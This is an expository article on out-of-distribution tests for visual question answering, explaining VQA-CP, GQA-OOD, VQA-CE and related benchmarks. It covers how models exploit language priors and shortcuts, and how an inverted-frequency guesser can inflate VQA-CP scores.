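# Out-of-distribution tests for visual question answering: do models understand the task or exploit shortcuts and format?

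## What is an out-of-distribution VQA test meant to reveal?

In visual question answering (VQA), a system answers a natural-language question about an image, such as "How many bikes are there?" or "Is this a vegetarian pizza?" The answer is usually a word or two. Its uses include telling blind people about their surroundings and searching image collections that have no captions. Today's VQA systems are vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text.

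Out-of-distribution (OOD) tests are meant to reveal when a model gives the right answer for the wrong reason. For example, if nearly all the bananas in its training data are yellow, a model can usually answer questions about a banana's colour correctly by saying "yellow", even without the picture. An OOD test differs statistically from some reference data, normally the model's training data, whereas an in-distribution (ID) test has the same statistical make-up as the reference.

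*VQA* (Agrawal, Lu and colleagues, 2015) introduced the dataset now known as VQA v1, which set the pattern for the field. One of its photographs shows a woman with bananas in place of a moustache, paired with the question "What is the mustache made of?" Nobody could answer this from the wording alone, and that was intentional. The instructions told crowd workers that a "smart robot" could already name the objects in a scene, and asked them to stump it with a question any person could answer from the picture. The workers wrote about 614,000 questions on 204,721 photographs, plus a smaller set on clip-art scenes.

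Ten other workers then answered each question, because people disagree: one writes "white", another "tan", a third "off-white". The marking rule gives credit according to how many of the ten agree with the model:

accuracy = min(number of annotators who gave the answer / 3, 1)

An answer that matches at least three of the ten annotators' answers gets full marks. The scoring script first lowercases the text, turns number words into digits and strips punctuation and articles, and the strings must then match exactly. If two annotators wrote "tan", a model that outputs "tan" scores min(2/3, 1) = 0.67. Official scores come out slightly lower because Agrawal, Lu and colleagues average the result over all ten ways of leaving one annotator out, to keep machine scores comparable with human ones. In two of those ten cases only one "tan" remains, which lowers the score to 0.60. *FRAMES-VQA* (Huang,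 Maneechotesuwan and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that combines ten VQA datasets, still uses this rule.

### Why a guesser scores well

Researchers usually test a model by splitting a dataset at random, training on one part and testing on the other, so every regularity in the training questions recurs in the test questions. In *Making the V in VQA Matter*, Goyal, Khot and colleagues (2016) found that in VQA v1 "tennis" is the right answer to 41% of questions that begin "What sport is", and "2" is the right answer to 39% of those that begin "How many". A program that stores the most common answer to each opening phrase can get all of these right without using the image. In *Don't Just Assume; Look and Answer*, Agrawal, Batra and colleagues (2017) attribute the problem to the split itself. "Tennis" is the most frequent sport in both the training and the validation questions, so memorising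 it raises a model's score.

Some of these regularities come from the world and some from how workers wrote the questions. Workers could see the picture as they wrote, so they seldom asked about things that were not in it. Goyal and colleagues found that always answering "yes" to questions starting "Do you see a" scores 87%.

The effect on early models was large. A 2015 network that received only the question reached 50.4% accuracy on VQA v1, and adding the image raised this to 57.8%. People who answered without the image scored only 40.8%, presumably because, unlike the network, they had not learned how often each answer appeared in the dataset. On "How many" questions, a simpler version of the network did slightly worse with the image than without it.

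VQA v2 was the first major correction to the original VQA dataset. For each question in the old dataset, Goyal and colleagues showed workers the original answer and 24 similar photographs, and asked them to pick one for which the question still made sense but had a different answer. Ten new workers then answered the question for the chosen photograph. The survey *Robust Visual Question Answering* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the result with the question "What sport is being played?", for which the answer is "tennis" for one image and "badminton" for its partner. A model that receives only the question must give the same answer for both images, so it gets at least one wrong.

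Some priors remained despite the pairing. Even with perfect pairing, a model that sees only the question could still score up to about 50%, and the pairing was far from perfect. For 22% of the questions, workers found no suitable partner among the 24 candidates, often because the alternative is rare, such as a banana that is not yellow. In about 9% of cases, the new annotators' majority answer matched the old one. The training and test portions also still had similar answer frequencies, so priors learned in training remained useful at test time. A question-only network trained on VQA v2 scored 43–44%, compared with 48% for its counterpart on the original data.

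Pairs allow a more direct check than overall accuracy. One model of the period, trained on the old data, gave the same answer for both images in 59.9% of pairs. Training on the balanced data reduced that share to 49.4%, but the model answered correctly for both images in only 17.7% of pairs. Agrawal, Batra and colleagues later re-sorted the questions into VQA-CP, where the common answers differ between training and test.

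### Shortcuts, language priors and format cues

A shortcut is a rule that lets a model answer correctly on familiar data without doing the intended task. *Language Prior Is Not the Only Shortcut* (Si, Meng and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a model that can answer "tennis" from a racket in the picture and the words "what sport" in the question, without working out what anyone is doing.

A language prior is the tendency of certain questions to have certain answers whatever the image shows. Shi and Lee give the example "What color is the grass?" in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Detection in Visual Question Answering*. If nearly all the grass in the training data is green, a model may answer "green" when shown a yellowed lawn. The prior is a property of the data, and it becomes a shortcut when a model relies on it instead of the image.

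A format cue is a surface feature of the prompt, the options, the examples or the expected answer that affects the score without bearing on the question's meaning. In the multiple-choice version of VQA v1, the options would have given away the type of question if "yes" and "no" had appeared only for yes/no questions. To prevent this, Agrawal, Lu and colleagues put the ten most popular answers, including "yes" and "no", in every list of 18. Such cues do appear in later benchmarks. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (2026) examines MM-UPD, which tests whether models recognise that a question has no valid answer. A simple classifier that used only the text separated answerable from unanswerable questions perfectly in one part of the benchmark and almost perfectly in another. It could do so because the benchmark's makers had produced the unanswerable items by deleting options or using stock wording,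 which left traces in the text.

### What can shift

"Out of distribution" means little unless we specify the reference distribution and what differs from it. Huang and colleagues use VQA v2 as their reference and sort other datasets mainly by which part differs.

| What changes | How the dataset changes it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Editing removes an object, which may or may not matter to the answer | IV-VQA, CV-VQA |
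| Question | Each question gets three new wordings | VQA-Rephrasings |
| Answer | Re-sorting changes which answers are common for a type of question | VQA-CP |
| Combination | Selection keeps cases where shortcuts that join image and question fail | VQA-CE |
| Whole source | Both images and questions come from elsewhere, such as photos taken by blind users | VizWiz, TextVQA, OK-VQA |

They count the datasets in the first four rows as near OOD, since these resemble VQA v2 but shift one aspect of it, and those in the last row as far OOD. They also count AdVQA as near OOD. People wrote its questions to make a model fail, so it differs from the other datasets more in how the questions were chosen than in which part of them changed.

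The shift in the answer row is unusual because it exists in the proportions of the data. Shi and Lee point out that no single image-question pair in a dataset like VQA-CP is unfamiliar. Yellowed grass, for example, also appeared in the training data, but less often. A blurred phone photograph, by contrast, is unfamiliar by itself. Shi and Lee study how to detect shifted questions so that a model could decline to answer them, which is a different task from answering them.

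### From a falling score to a conclusion

The reasoning behind these tests is familiar from animal psychology. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, tell of rats that seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in wall colour, although rats see colour poorly. The rats were smelling the paint. Once the experimenters controlled for odour, the talent disappeared. (The story reached print by way of a personal communication, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.)

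In a cleaner case from the same paper, a small network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. A rule based on shape, the number of white pixels, or position would have worked equally well on more pictures of that kind, so testing on them could not show which rule the network had learned. When the researchers moved the shapes around, accuracy fell to chance, which showed that the network had been using position.

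An out-of-distribution VQA test changes the data so that a cue that used to predict the answer no longer does, and leaves the task otherwise the same. If accuracy falls, we infer that the model was using the cue.

"Otherwise as it was" is the difficult part, because the new questions may simply be harder. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, show how many things a single drop can mix together. Write P for the familiar data, Q for the shifted data and S for the kinds of input that both contain. Let R_P(x) and R_Q(x) be the model's average error on input x under each. Then

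error on Q − error on P = (E_S[R_P] − E_P[R_P]) + E_S[R_Q − R_P] + (E_Q[R_Q] − E_S[R_Q])

where E_S, for instance, is the average over inputs drawn from S. The opening bracket is large when the shared inputs are ones the model already found hard. The middle term compares like inputs with like, and is large when the relation between input and answer has changed. The closing bracket is the cost of inputs that were rare or absent in training. A broken cue belongs in the middle. If one describes each item only by its question type, which the method allows, a change in the usual answers lands there, but so do pictures that are harder to make out. The method therefore narrows the problem without removing it, and Cai and colleagues tried it on employment records and satellite images, not on VQA.

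One practical check is to compare a model's score on a new dataset with the scores of models trained on that dataset. Shi and Lee tested X-VLM, a 2021 model trained on VQA v2, on two other datasets. It scored 55.8% on GQA, which has computer-generated questions about real photographs, and 32.9% on CLEVR, which has rendered geometric shapes. The best models trained on those datasets reached 73.6% on GQA and 99.8% on CLEVR, so CLEVR is not hard in itself. But the gap does not show that X-VLM used a shortcut, since long questions about cubes and spheres may have been new to it.

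A model can score lower on new questions because they are harder, even if it was not guessing on the original ones. In *Do Vision-Language Models See or Guess?*, Singla, Garg and colleagues (2026) kept 540 images fixed and changed only the questions. Qwen3.5-9B scored 69.3% on the original questions and 42.0% on new ones that another model had written from the image alone. Singla and colleagues warn that the new questions might be harder for reasons unrelated to vision, and their control supports the warning. Without the image, the six smaller open-weight models they checked, including Qwen3.5-9B, got only 5–9% of the *original* questions right, so lost guesswork can explain little of the 27-point drop. Human reviewers also had to correct 43% of the answers generated for the new questions, which suggests that these questions were hard to answer correctly.

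The specific wrong answer a model gives is better evidence. In *Seeing is Believing*, Ma, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) collected 4,500 multiple-choice questions about scenes that are rare but possible. They asked a model each question without the image to find its default answer, and dropped the questions where the default was correct. Then they added the image and counted how often the model kept its default. GPT-5.5 did so in 26% of cases, Gemini 3 Flash preview in 29% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 30%, so language priors still affect models' answers, as they did in 2015.

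In the same experiment, GPT-5.5 was wrong on about 30% of these questions, so nearly nine in ten of its errors were its own default answer. The proportion is about the same for the other two models. Difficulty alone does not explain this pattern, because each question had four options, and if errors were spread evenly over the three wrong ones, only a third would have been the default.

A model can also keep its score by relying on another shortcut, so a steady score doesn't show that it understands the task. VQA-CP breaks the link between question type and answer but leaves visual cues, such as a racket in the picture, in place. Si and colleagues built nine test sets, each aimed at a different cue based on question types, keywords, visible objects or combinations of these. LMH, a training method designed to stop a model from guessing by question type, had raised an older model's score on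 VQA-CP from 41.6% to 52.0%, but it lowered the same model's average over the nine sets from 46.8% to 45.9%.

Current models also complicate these tests because they do not all share the same priors. Ma, Zhuang and colleagues found that models agreed on their default answers less than 80% of the time, and that models could correctly answer more than 15% of the items in earlier benchmarks of this kind without the image. Some of these correct answers came from lucky guesses or badly worded questions. In other cases, the answer meant to be surprising was the model's default, so a correct reply does not show whether the model used the image.

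Si and colleagues argue that the more kinds of shift a model withstands at once, the more confident we can be that it has learned the intended task. That seems right, but such tests cover only the cues that somebody thought to look for, and Si and colleagues concede that the object labels available for their images were not rich or specific enough.

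## How can a test be built so that guessing from training statistics fails?

A model that has memorised common answers loses marks only on questions where those answers are wrong, so a test needs many such questions. Three datasets provide them in different ways. VQA-CP redivides an existing dataset into training and test sets so that the common answers differ between the two. GQA-OOD keeps the training data unchanged and scores questions with rare answers separately from those with frequent ones. VQA-CE uses a program to find simple guessing rules in the training data, then tests models on questions where every applicable rule gives a wrong answer.

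The models in this section date from 2015 to 2019 and are far weaker than today's, but researchers still use the tests. *Integrating Object Interaction Self-Attention and GAN-Based Debiasing for Visual Question Answering* (2025) calls the two versions of VQA-CP the main benchmarks for studying bias in VQA, and *VTK-Bench* (2026) lists VQA-CP beside newer tests of language priors.

### Re-sorting the questions: VQA-CP

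VQA-CP stands for "Visual Question Answering under Changing Priors". Agrawal and colleagues made one version from VQA v1 and another from VQA v2. For each, they pooled the original training and validation questions and split them again. They did not use the official test questions because the answers were not public.

They began by grouping questions that share both their opening words and their correct answer. "What color is the dog?" and "What color is the plate?" belong to the same group if the answer to both is "white". If the dog is black, its question belongs to a different group. A greedy procedure, which makes the best available choice at each step and never revises it, then assigns whole groups to one side or the other:

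1. Take the next group. Unless it is already in the training set, put it in the test set.
2. List the words in the test groups' opening phrases and answers that no training group contains yet.
3. Among the unassigned groups, find the one that covers the most words on this list, and put it in the training set.
4. Repeat until the test set holds about a third of the data, then put everything left over in the training set.

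The middle steps keep models from failing simply because the test uses words they never saw in training. Suppose the group "What color is the" with the answer "black" is in the test set. The procedure then adds to the training set a group that contains "black" and most of the same opening words, such as "What color are the" with the answer "black". A model can then learn what black looks like, but never from a question that begins "What color is the". In the version made from VQA v2, 99% of the distinct words in the test questions, excluding words like "is" and "the", also occur in training questions, and the 1,000 most common training answers cover about 96% of the test answers.

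VQA-CP v2 has about 438,000 training questions on 121,000 images and 220,000 test questions on 98,000 images. The same image can appear in both sets because the procedure assigns questions to each set without regard to image. This overlap suits the test because Agrawal and colleagues wanted the answers to shift while the images stayed alike. For example, the most frequent answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in the training set and "baseball" in the test set.

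Keeping the groups whole makes the shift severe, because an answer that is correct for an opening phrase in the test was never the agreed answer for that phrase in training. In VQA-CP v1, for example, the usual training answer to questions that begin "Is there a" is "no", and the correct test answer is "yes". Performance on these questions dropped by about 70% for all the models. Learning "no" may have been reasonable, since "yes" was never the agreed answer for that phrase in the training set. A model could get these questions right only by applying what it had learned from other phrases, such as "Are there".

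The scores below are percentages. Each model appears twice, once trained and tested on the ordinary VQA v2 data and once on the re-sorted data.

| Model | Uses the image | VQA v2 | VQA-CP v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question-type prior | No | 32.06 | 8.76 |
| Question-only network | No | 43.01 | 15.95 |
| The same network with the image added | Yes | 51.61 | 19.73 |
| NMN | Yes | 51.62 | 27.47 |
| SAN | Yes | 52.02 | 24.96 |
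| MCB | Yes | 59.71 | 36.33 |

A guesser that always gives the most common training answer for a question's opening words (the question-type prior) should score zero on VQA-CP. It scores 8.76% only because annotators disagree and the scoring rule gives partial credit for minority answers.

All five trained models lost between 23 and 32 points, including MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA Challenge. On yes/no questions, they scored between 34% and 41%, below the roughly 50% expected from random guessing. A model that only failed to read the images well would score closer to chance. To score below chance, a model has to favour the wrong answer systematically, as we would expect if it were repeating the training prior.

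The models did even worse on number questions. All five scored between 11% and 12%, about the same as the guesser's 11.70%, so whatever they had learned about counting did not carry over to the new split. On the remaining questions, about things like colours, objects and sports, MCB fell only from 51.76% to 40.57%, so it must have been using the image a good deal for those.

The ranking of the models also changed. Stacked Attention Networks (SAN) weigh the regions of an image by their relevance to the question, in several rounds. Neural Module Networks (NMN) assemble small modules, such as one that finds dogs and one that counts them, to match the structure of the question. SAN scored slightly higher than NMN on VQA v2 (52.02% vs. 51.62%), but lower on VQA-CP v2 (24.96% vs. 27.47%).

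NMN's modular design probably helped a little, but the reversal on v2 is weak evidence for this. SAN's original lead there was only 0.4 points. When Agrawal and colleagues drew the v2 split four times with different random seeds, to compare SAN with a model of their own, SAN's score varied from 22.69% to 26.07%, a spread wider than NMN's lead on the one split where both models ran. But the same reversal occurred on v1, where SAN led by a point before the re-sorting and trailed by almost three afterwards. NMN still lost 24 points, perhaps because it also has a component that reads the whole question and can store priors.

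A practical drawback of VQA-CP is that every model must be retrained on the new training set, so the two scores in each row of the table come from two separately trained networks with the same design. The dataset was also released without an in-distribution test or a validation set, which researchers need for choosing settings.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *X-GGM*, a paper on a training method, worked around both gaps by holding back 40,000 random training questions as an in-distribution test and setting aside 40,000 random test questions for choosing between models. They could then score the same trained network on familiar and shifted questions. UpDn, a 2018 model that works from the objects a detector finds in the image, scored 64.73% on the familiar questions and 38.82% on the shifted ones. This large fall therefore does not come from comparing two different training runs.

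### Scoring rare answers separately: GQA-OOD

Kervadec, Antipov and colleagues (2020) objected to VQA-CP in *Roses are Red, Violets are Blue... But Should VQA expect Them To?*, partly because a model trained on data without real-world tendencies, such as most roses being red, learns from conditions that are rare in practice. Their alternative, GQA-OOD, keeps the GQA training set with all its natural imbalances and changes only the validation and test questions.

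GQA suits this approach because a program generated its questions from annotations of the objects in each photograph, their attributes and their relations. Each question therefore has a label for its "local group", which combines the kind of question with the thing it asks about, whereas VQA-CP groups questions only by their opening words. With local groups, "red" can count as a common answer for roses and a rare one for violets.

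Kervadec and colleagues then looked for groups in which a few answers dominate. They measured this with Shannon entropy, which is highest when all answers are equally common. If p_i is the share of questions in the group with answer i, and d is the number of different answers, then

normalised entropy = −Σ p_i log p_i / log d

Dividing by log d puts groups with different numbers of possible answers on the same scale, from 0 (every question has the same answer) to 1 (all answers are equally common). The benchmark keeps only groups that score below 0.9. A group with two possible answers, such as "yes" and "no", is kept only if the more common answer is correct for at least about 68% of its questions.

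Within each remaining group, an answer belongs to the "tail" if

count of the answer ≤ α × mean count per answer, with α = 1.2

and otherwise to the "head". Suppose a group of 100 questions about objects on walls has the answers "picture" (70 times), "mirror" (15), "clock" (10) and "star" (5). The normalised entropy is

(0.250 + 0.285 + 0.230 + 0.150) / 1.386 = 0.66

so the group qualifies. The mean count is 25, which puts the threshold at 30. "Mirror", "clock" and "star" are all tail answers, and "picture" is the only head answer. A model that always says "picture" scores 70% overall, 100% on the head and 0% on the tail.

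The benchmark reports accuracy on all questions, on the head and on the tail, together with a relative gap:

Δ = (head accuracy − tail accuracy) / tail accuracy

A model with 60% accuracy on the head and 50% on the tail has a gap of 20%, because the 10-point difference is divided by the tail accuracy. The validation split has 51,045 questions, about a third of them in the tail, and the test split has 2,796, of which 1,063 are in the tail. The project page, *GQA OOD*, provides the head and tail questions as separate files that work with GQA's usual scoring script, so testing a model already trained on GQA takes little extra work.

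| Model | All | Head | Tail | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question-type prior (no image) | 21.6 | 24.1 | 17.8 | 35.4 |
| LSTM (no image) | 30.7 | 34.8 | 24.0 | 45.0 |
| UpDn | 46.4 | 49.1 | 42.1 | 16.6 |
| BAN4 | 50.2 | 51.9 | 47.2 | 9.9 |
| MCAN | 50.8 | 53.4 | 46.5 | 14.8 |
| MMN | 52.7 | 55.5 | 48.0 | 15.6 |
| LXMERT | 54.6 | 57.7 | 49.8 | 15.9 |

The two baselines that receive no image have by far the largest gaps, as expected if the measure works. All the models that use the image also do worse on the tail, by about five to eight points. The guesser's 17.8% on the tail may seem odd after the "picture" example. This is probably because Kervadec and colleagues computed its guesses over broader groups than the ones that define the tail, so the answer it guesses can be common in the broad group and rare in the narrow one.

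The relative gap is easy to misread on its own. BAN4 has the smallest gap of the seven models, yet LXMERT beats it on both the head and the tail, and a model that scored 10% on each would have no gap. With only 1,063 tail questions, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so small differences, such as MMN's 48.0% against BAN4's 47.2%, don't reliably show which model handles rare answers better.

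To check that tail accuracy measures reliance on priors, Kervadec and colleagues trained UpDn on two versions of GQA. GQA's creators had partly evened out the answers in the standard version. The raw version has stronger imbalances and ten times as many questions, so Kervadec and colleagues split it into ten parts and averaged the results. Overall accuracy was almost the same for the two versions, 60.7% and 59.8%. On the tail, however, models trained on the raw version scored 41.9%, compared with 45.4% for those trained on the standard version.

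The researchers then lowered α so that only rarer answers counted as tail. In the example of objects on walls, α = 0.5 would leave "clock" and "star", and α = 0.3 would leave only "star". Accuracy on the rarest answers was 24.6% after training on the smoothed data and 18.3% after training on the raw data, which is 26% lower in relative terms. This is good evidence for the measure, because they knew in advance which model was trained on more biased data.

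LXMERT wrongly gave a head answer to 25% of the tail questions at the usual setting of α, and to 42% at α = 0.3. For the tail question "Which kind of clothing is white?", the correct answer was "glove", but LXMERT and several other models answered "coat", MCAN answered "jacket", and the LSTM, which was not given the image, answered "shirt".

Another result from the same paper makes it less clear that the models ignore the image. Kervadec and colleagues built a small model with "perfect sight", which receives GQA's own list of objects, attributes and relations in place of the picture. Its accuracy hardly changed as the answers became rarer. It was trained on the same imbalanced questions as the other models, so imbalance alone doesn't make a model guess. Models plausibly fall back on the prior when they can't make out the image well. If so, better vision would reduce the guessing without any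 training against it.

The comparison makes the perfect-sight model look better than it is, though, because GQA's questions came from the same annotations the model was given as input. That input therefore contained the answer in nearly the same words as the question, whereas real pictures come without such labels.

Kervadec and colleagues acknowledge that GQA's questions have an artificial style and a narrow vocabulary, which covers about 70% of the answers in VQA v2. They think knowing exactly what each question is about justifies these limitations.

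### Searching for guessing rules: VQA-CE

VQA-CP and GQA-OOD both use the question alone to define which answers are common. But a model may also guess from a word in the question combined with an object in the picture. *Beyond Question-Based Biases* (Dancette, Cadène and colleagues, 2021) searches automatically for such combinations and collects the questions on which they fail into a test called VQA-CE, where CE stands for "CounterExamples".

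They first reduced each training example in VQA v2 to a checklist of which of about 13,000 words occur in the question, which of 1,600 kinds of object a detector found in the image, and which of 3,000 answers is correct. They deliberately left out word order and object positions, so a rule that works on the checklist cannot involve much understanding of the scene.

A data-mining program then searched for sets of items that often occur together. A set that includes an answer becomes a rule. "What", "sport", a racket and "tennis", for instance, give the rule

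what + sport + [racket in the image] → tennis

A rule's support is the number of training examples that match its left-hand side, and its confidence is the share of those examples for which its answer is correct. The tennis rule has a support of 667 and a confidence of 98.05%.

Dancette and colleagues filtered the rules as follows:

- The words and objects in a rule must occur together with its answer in at least about eight training examples.
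- The rule's confidence must be at least 30%. They chose both this limit and the previous one by trying several and keeping those that made the rules, taken together, most accurate on the validation set.
- If two rules have the same left-hand side, only the more confident one stays. If "is" and "there" lead to "yes" 70% of the time and to "no" 30% of the time, the "no" rule goes.
- A longer rule goes if a shorter one gives the same answer with higher confidence. A rule from "is", "there" and "cat" to "yes" with a confidence of 60% adds nothing to the rule without "cat".

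About 1.12 million rules remained, more than twice the number of training examples the program had searched, though many of the rules overlap. Roughly 50,000 use only words, 77,000 use only objects, and the rest, about 90% of the total, use both.

The last step was to apply the rules to the 214,354 validation questions. The "easy" subset consists of the 147,681 questions for which at least one matching rule gives the correct answer. The counterexamples are the 63,298 questions for which at least one rule matches but every matching rule gives a wrong answer. Dancette and colleagues set aside the remaining 3,375 questions, which match no rule.

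The tennis rule matches 291 validation questions and is right on all but three. One exception is "What sport field is in the background?", asked about a picture with a racket in it. The answer is "soccer". To get it right, a model has to use the words "field" and "background" and then find the field.

| Model | All questions | Easy | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mined rules | 42.26 | 61.13 | 0.00 |
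| Image-Only | 23.70 | 33.58 | 1.58 |
| Question-Only | 44.12 | 58.61 | 11.59 |
| SAN | 55.61 | 68.45 | 26.64 |
| UpDn | 63.52 | 76.69 | 33.91 |
| BLOCK | 63.89 | 77.65 | 32.91 |
| ViLBERT | 67.77 | 80.50 | 39.24 |

The top row shows a program that answers by a weighted vote of the mined rules. It scores 42.26% overall, nearly as much as a neural network that receives only the question, and necessarily scores zero on the counterexamples. The four models that use both question and image score 28 to 31 points lower on the counterexamples than overall. ViLBERT, which had learned from a large collection of captioned images before its VQA training, did best on both subsets.

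BLOCK scores 0.37 points higher than UpDn overall, which would count as progress on a leaderboard. But it scores a full point lower on the counterexamples, so its advantage comes entirely from questions that a simple rule would also have answered correctly.

Part of the drop in scores would occur even for a model that used no shortcuts, because the counterexamples include few yes/no questions. Many rules end in "yes" and many others in "no", so for most yes/no questions at least one matching rule happens to be right, and the question counts as easy. The counterexamples are mostly questions that begin with words like "what", "where" and "why", which are harder for any model. On ordinary VQA v2 data, MCB scored 77.91% on yes/no questions but only 51.76% on questions whose answer was not yes, no or a number.

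Dancette and colleagues found stronger evidence by measuring how often a model gave the answer that each rule predicts. One rule predicts "surfing" if the question contains "doing" and the image contains a man, a surfboard and a hand. It matches 55 validation questions and is wrong on seven of them. UpDn and ViLBERT answered "surfing" all 55 times. The network without the image did so only about a quarter of the time, so the shortcut depends on the image. But this rule is one of a handful with the highest agreement among more than a million, so it doesn't show how widespread such shortcuts are.

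The object detector also makes errors. In one supposed counterexample to a skateboarding rule, it had mistaken a scooter for a skateboard, so the rule should never have applied. Dancette and colleagues checked the counterexamples by hand and judged that only a minority had wrong or ambiguous annotations. They also repeated the analysis with object labels made by people. UpDn then scored 37.77% on the counterexamples and ViLBERT 43.32%, each about four points higher than with the detector's labels, so most of the drop in accuracy remained.

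### What each test requires and which shortcuts it covers

| | VQA-CP v2 | GQA-OOD | VQA-CE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | VQA v2 | GQA | VQA v2 |
| Retraining | Yes, on a new training set | No, if the model was trained on GQA | No, if the model was trained on VQA v2 |
| Shifted validation set | No | Yes | No |
| Questions that guessing should fail | About 220,000 | 1,063 in the test part, 17,163 in validation | 63,298 |
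| Shortcut covered | From opening words to answer | From the kind of question and its subject to answer | From combinations of question words and objects to answer |

VQA-CP requires retraining, which takes time and money, and its results show what a type of model learns from an unusual training set. GQA-OOD and VQA-CE test a finished model trained on ordinary data, so their results are closer to what someone planning to use that model would want to know.

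Researchers disagree about using a shifted validation set to choose a model's settings. Kervadec and colleagues count having one as an advantage of GQA-OOD, because people working with VQA-CP had been choosing their settings on the test set for lack of an alternative. Si and colleagues reply that in real use nobody knows the shift in advance, so the choice should rest on in-distribution data alone. The selection data matters little for an ordinary model. In Si and colleagues' experiments, UpDn averaged 46.80% on shifted questions when they selected it on in-distribution data and 47.08% when they selected it on the shifted test questions themselves. It matters much more for methods designed to reduce bias, some of which owe their apparent gains to selection on shifted data.

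The size of the drop in accuracy also depends heavily on how the test was built. UpDn loses 26 points on VQA-CP in the single-network comparison, 30 on VQA-CE and only 7 between head and tail on GQA-OOD. These numbers all describe one model design, but they don't measure the same weakness. VQA-CP removes the correct pairings of phrase and answer from training, and VQA-CE keeps only the questions on which every matching rule fails. GQA-OOD is milder in both respects because its training set had already been smoothed and, with α at 1.2, its tail includes even answers slightly more common than average.

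The visual cues that VQA-CP leaves in place still help predict answers on its test set. Dancette and colleagues' mined rules got about 22% of the answers right there, compared with 15.95% for the question-only network. GQA-OOD has a similar gap because it also groups answers by what the question asks. VQA-CE includes visual cues, but only those that can be expressed as a list of words and detected objects. Ma and colleagues criticize such datasets more broadly for relying mainly on hand-made heuristic rules.

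The nine test sets of Si and colleagues, known together as VQA-VS, carry the head-and-tail method over to cues in the image. They took the questions of VQA v2, drew new training and test sets from them at random, and labelled each question with the word and the object most closely tied to its answer. To find these they used

MI(w, a) = log [ f(w, a) / (f(w) × f(a) / K) ]

where f counts the examples that contain the word w, the answer a, or both, and K is the number of examples. Suppose that among 1,000 questions 50 contain "banana", 100 have the answer "yellow", and 40 have both. Chance alone would give 50 × 100 / 1,000 = 5 overlaps, so the score is log(40/5), or about 2.1. The word with the highest score becomes the question's keyword, and a similar calculation selects its key object. Grouping the questions by keyword, by object or by some combination, and then applying the same entropy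 limit and the same factor of 1.2 as GQA-OOD, gives one tail for each kind of cue.

UpDn scored 65.20% on the ordinary test questions, 32.43% on the tail for question types and 33.39% on the tail for key objects. LXMERT scored 72.21%, 36.46% and 37.69%. These scores suggest that visible objects mislead models about as much as opening words do, but the two tails are far from independent, because 79% of the questions in the question-type tail are also in the object tail.

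Si and colleagues also varied the training data, more finely than any of the other comparisons did. They trained UpDn on different mixtures of head and tail examples, keeping the total number fixed. As the share of head examples rose, accuracy on the tail dropped substantially for all nine cues. Accuracy on the head levelled off once head examples made up 30% of the mixture. The model thus learns common answers quickly, and adding more head examples beyond that point mainly lowers accuracy on the tail.

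All these constructions assume that we know what data a model has learned from, and by 2019 that was already becoming doubtful. On VQA-CP v2, Jiang and colleagues report 63.90% for LXMERT, whereas Si and colleagues report 47.19%. Different test questions and training details may explain part of this difference, but LXMERT's pretraining is an obvious possible cause. LXMERT is pretrained on about nine million pairs of images and text, which originally included questions from GQA's validation set. Kervadec and colleagues removed those questions and repeated the pretraining before they tested the model. Dancette and colleagues gave no VQA-CP score for ViLBERT because of its pretraining data. If a model has already seen the test questions, or similar ones in their usual proportions, re-sorting the final training set no longer determines which priors it has learned.

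## Can a high score on a shifted test be earned without understanding?

A program can earn a high score on a shifted test without understanding the task. By 2020, researchers had published many training methods that raised scores on VQA-CP, the best of them from about 40% to above 50%. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (Teney, Kafle and colleagues, 2020) compared several of these methods with a program that receives no image. The program matches the opening words of the question to a list and draws an answer at random. It beat all the published methods in the comparison on yes/no and number questions.

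Teney and colleagues present this as an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target. They found three common practices that defeat the purpose of VQA-CP:

- Researchers designed methods around the known construction of the dataset.
- They used the test set to choose settings and to decide when to stop training, because VQA-CP has no validation set.
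- They measured ID accuracy on a second copy of the model, which they had retrained on VQA v2.

Some of the criticised methods were Teney's own. One, "unshuffling", worked best on VQA-CP when it used the question-type labels that had defined the split.

### Guessing from inverted frequencies

Because VQA-CP never divides a group of questions with the same opening words and answer, an answer that is common for an opening phrase in training tends to be rare for it in the test, and the other way round. Teney and colleagues describe the two distributions as roughly inverse:

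P_test(a | t) ∝ 1 / P_train(a | t)

where t is the question type, one of 65 sets of opening words, and a is an answer. The test answers still appear in the training counts, presumably because annotators disagree and some of them gave the minority answer.

The guessing program counts how often each answer occurs with each question type in training, then picks answers at random with probabilities proportional to the reciprocals of those frequencies. If 95% of the training answers for a question type are "no" and 5% are "yes", the reciprocals are 1/0.95 ≈ 1.05 and 1/0.05 = 20. Rescaled to add up to 1, they give "yes" a probability of 95%.

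The table shows the results in percent. The ID column uses 8,000 questions that Teney and colleagues held back from the VQA-CP training set, and the other columns use the VQA-CP test set.

| Method | ID, all | Test, all | Yes/no | Number | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, training frequencies | 37.62 | 10.44 | 25.87 | 9.27 | 2.57 |
| Random, inverted frequencies | 24.35 | 31.81 | 83.25 | 49.30 | 0.02 |
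| UpDn | 64.73 | 38.82 | 42.98 | 12.18 | 43.95 |
| UpDn, top answer masked | 30.90 | 40.61 | 82.44 | 27.63 | 22.26 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 5 | 59.28 | 51.15 | 75.06 | 24.30 | 45.99 |
| UpDn, random-image penalty, λ = 12 | 54.24 | 55.37 | 83.89 | 41.60 | 44.20 |

The inverted guesser fails on the "other" questions because they have over a thousand possible answers. But Teney and colleagues note that a simple classifier can predict for more than 99% of questions whether the answer will be yes/no, a number or something else. One could therefore use the guesser for the yes/no and number questions and plain UpDn for the rest. The overall scores imply that about 29% of the test questions are yes/no and 15% are number questions, so this hybrid would score about 56%, more than any method in the comparison.

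The masking experiment removes a trained UpDn model's top answer to every question and uses its second choice instead. On yes/no questions, the second choice is usually the opposite answer, and accuracy rises from 42.98% to 82.44%. Discarding the top answer raises the overall VQA-CP score by almost two points, even though accuracy on the "other" questions halves and overall in-distribution accuracy falls from 64.73% to 30.90%.

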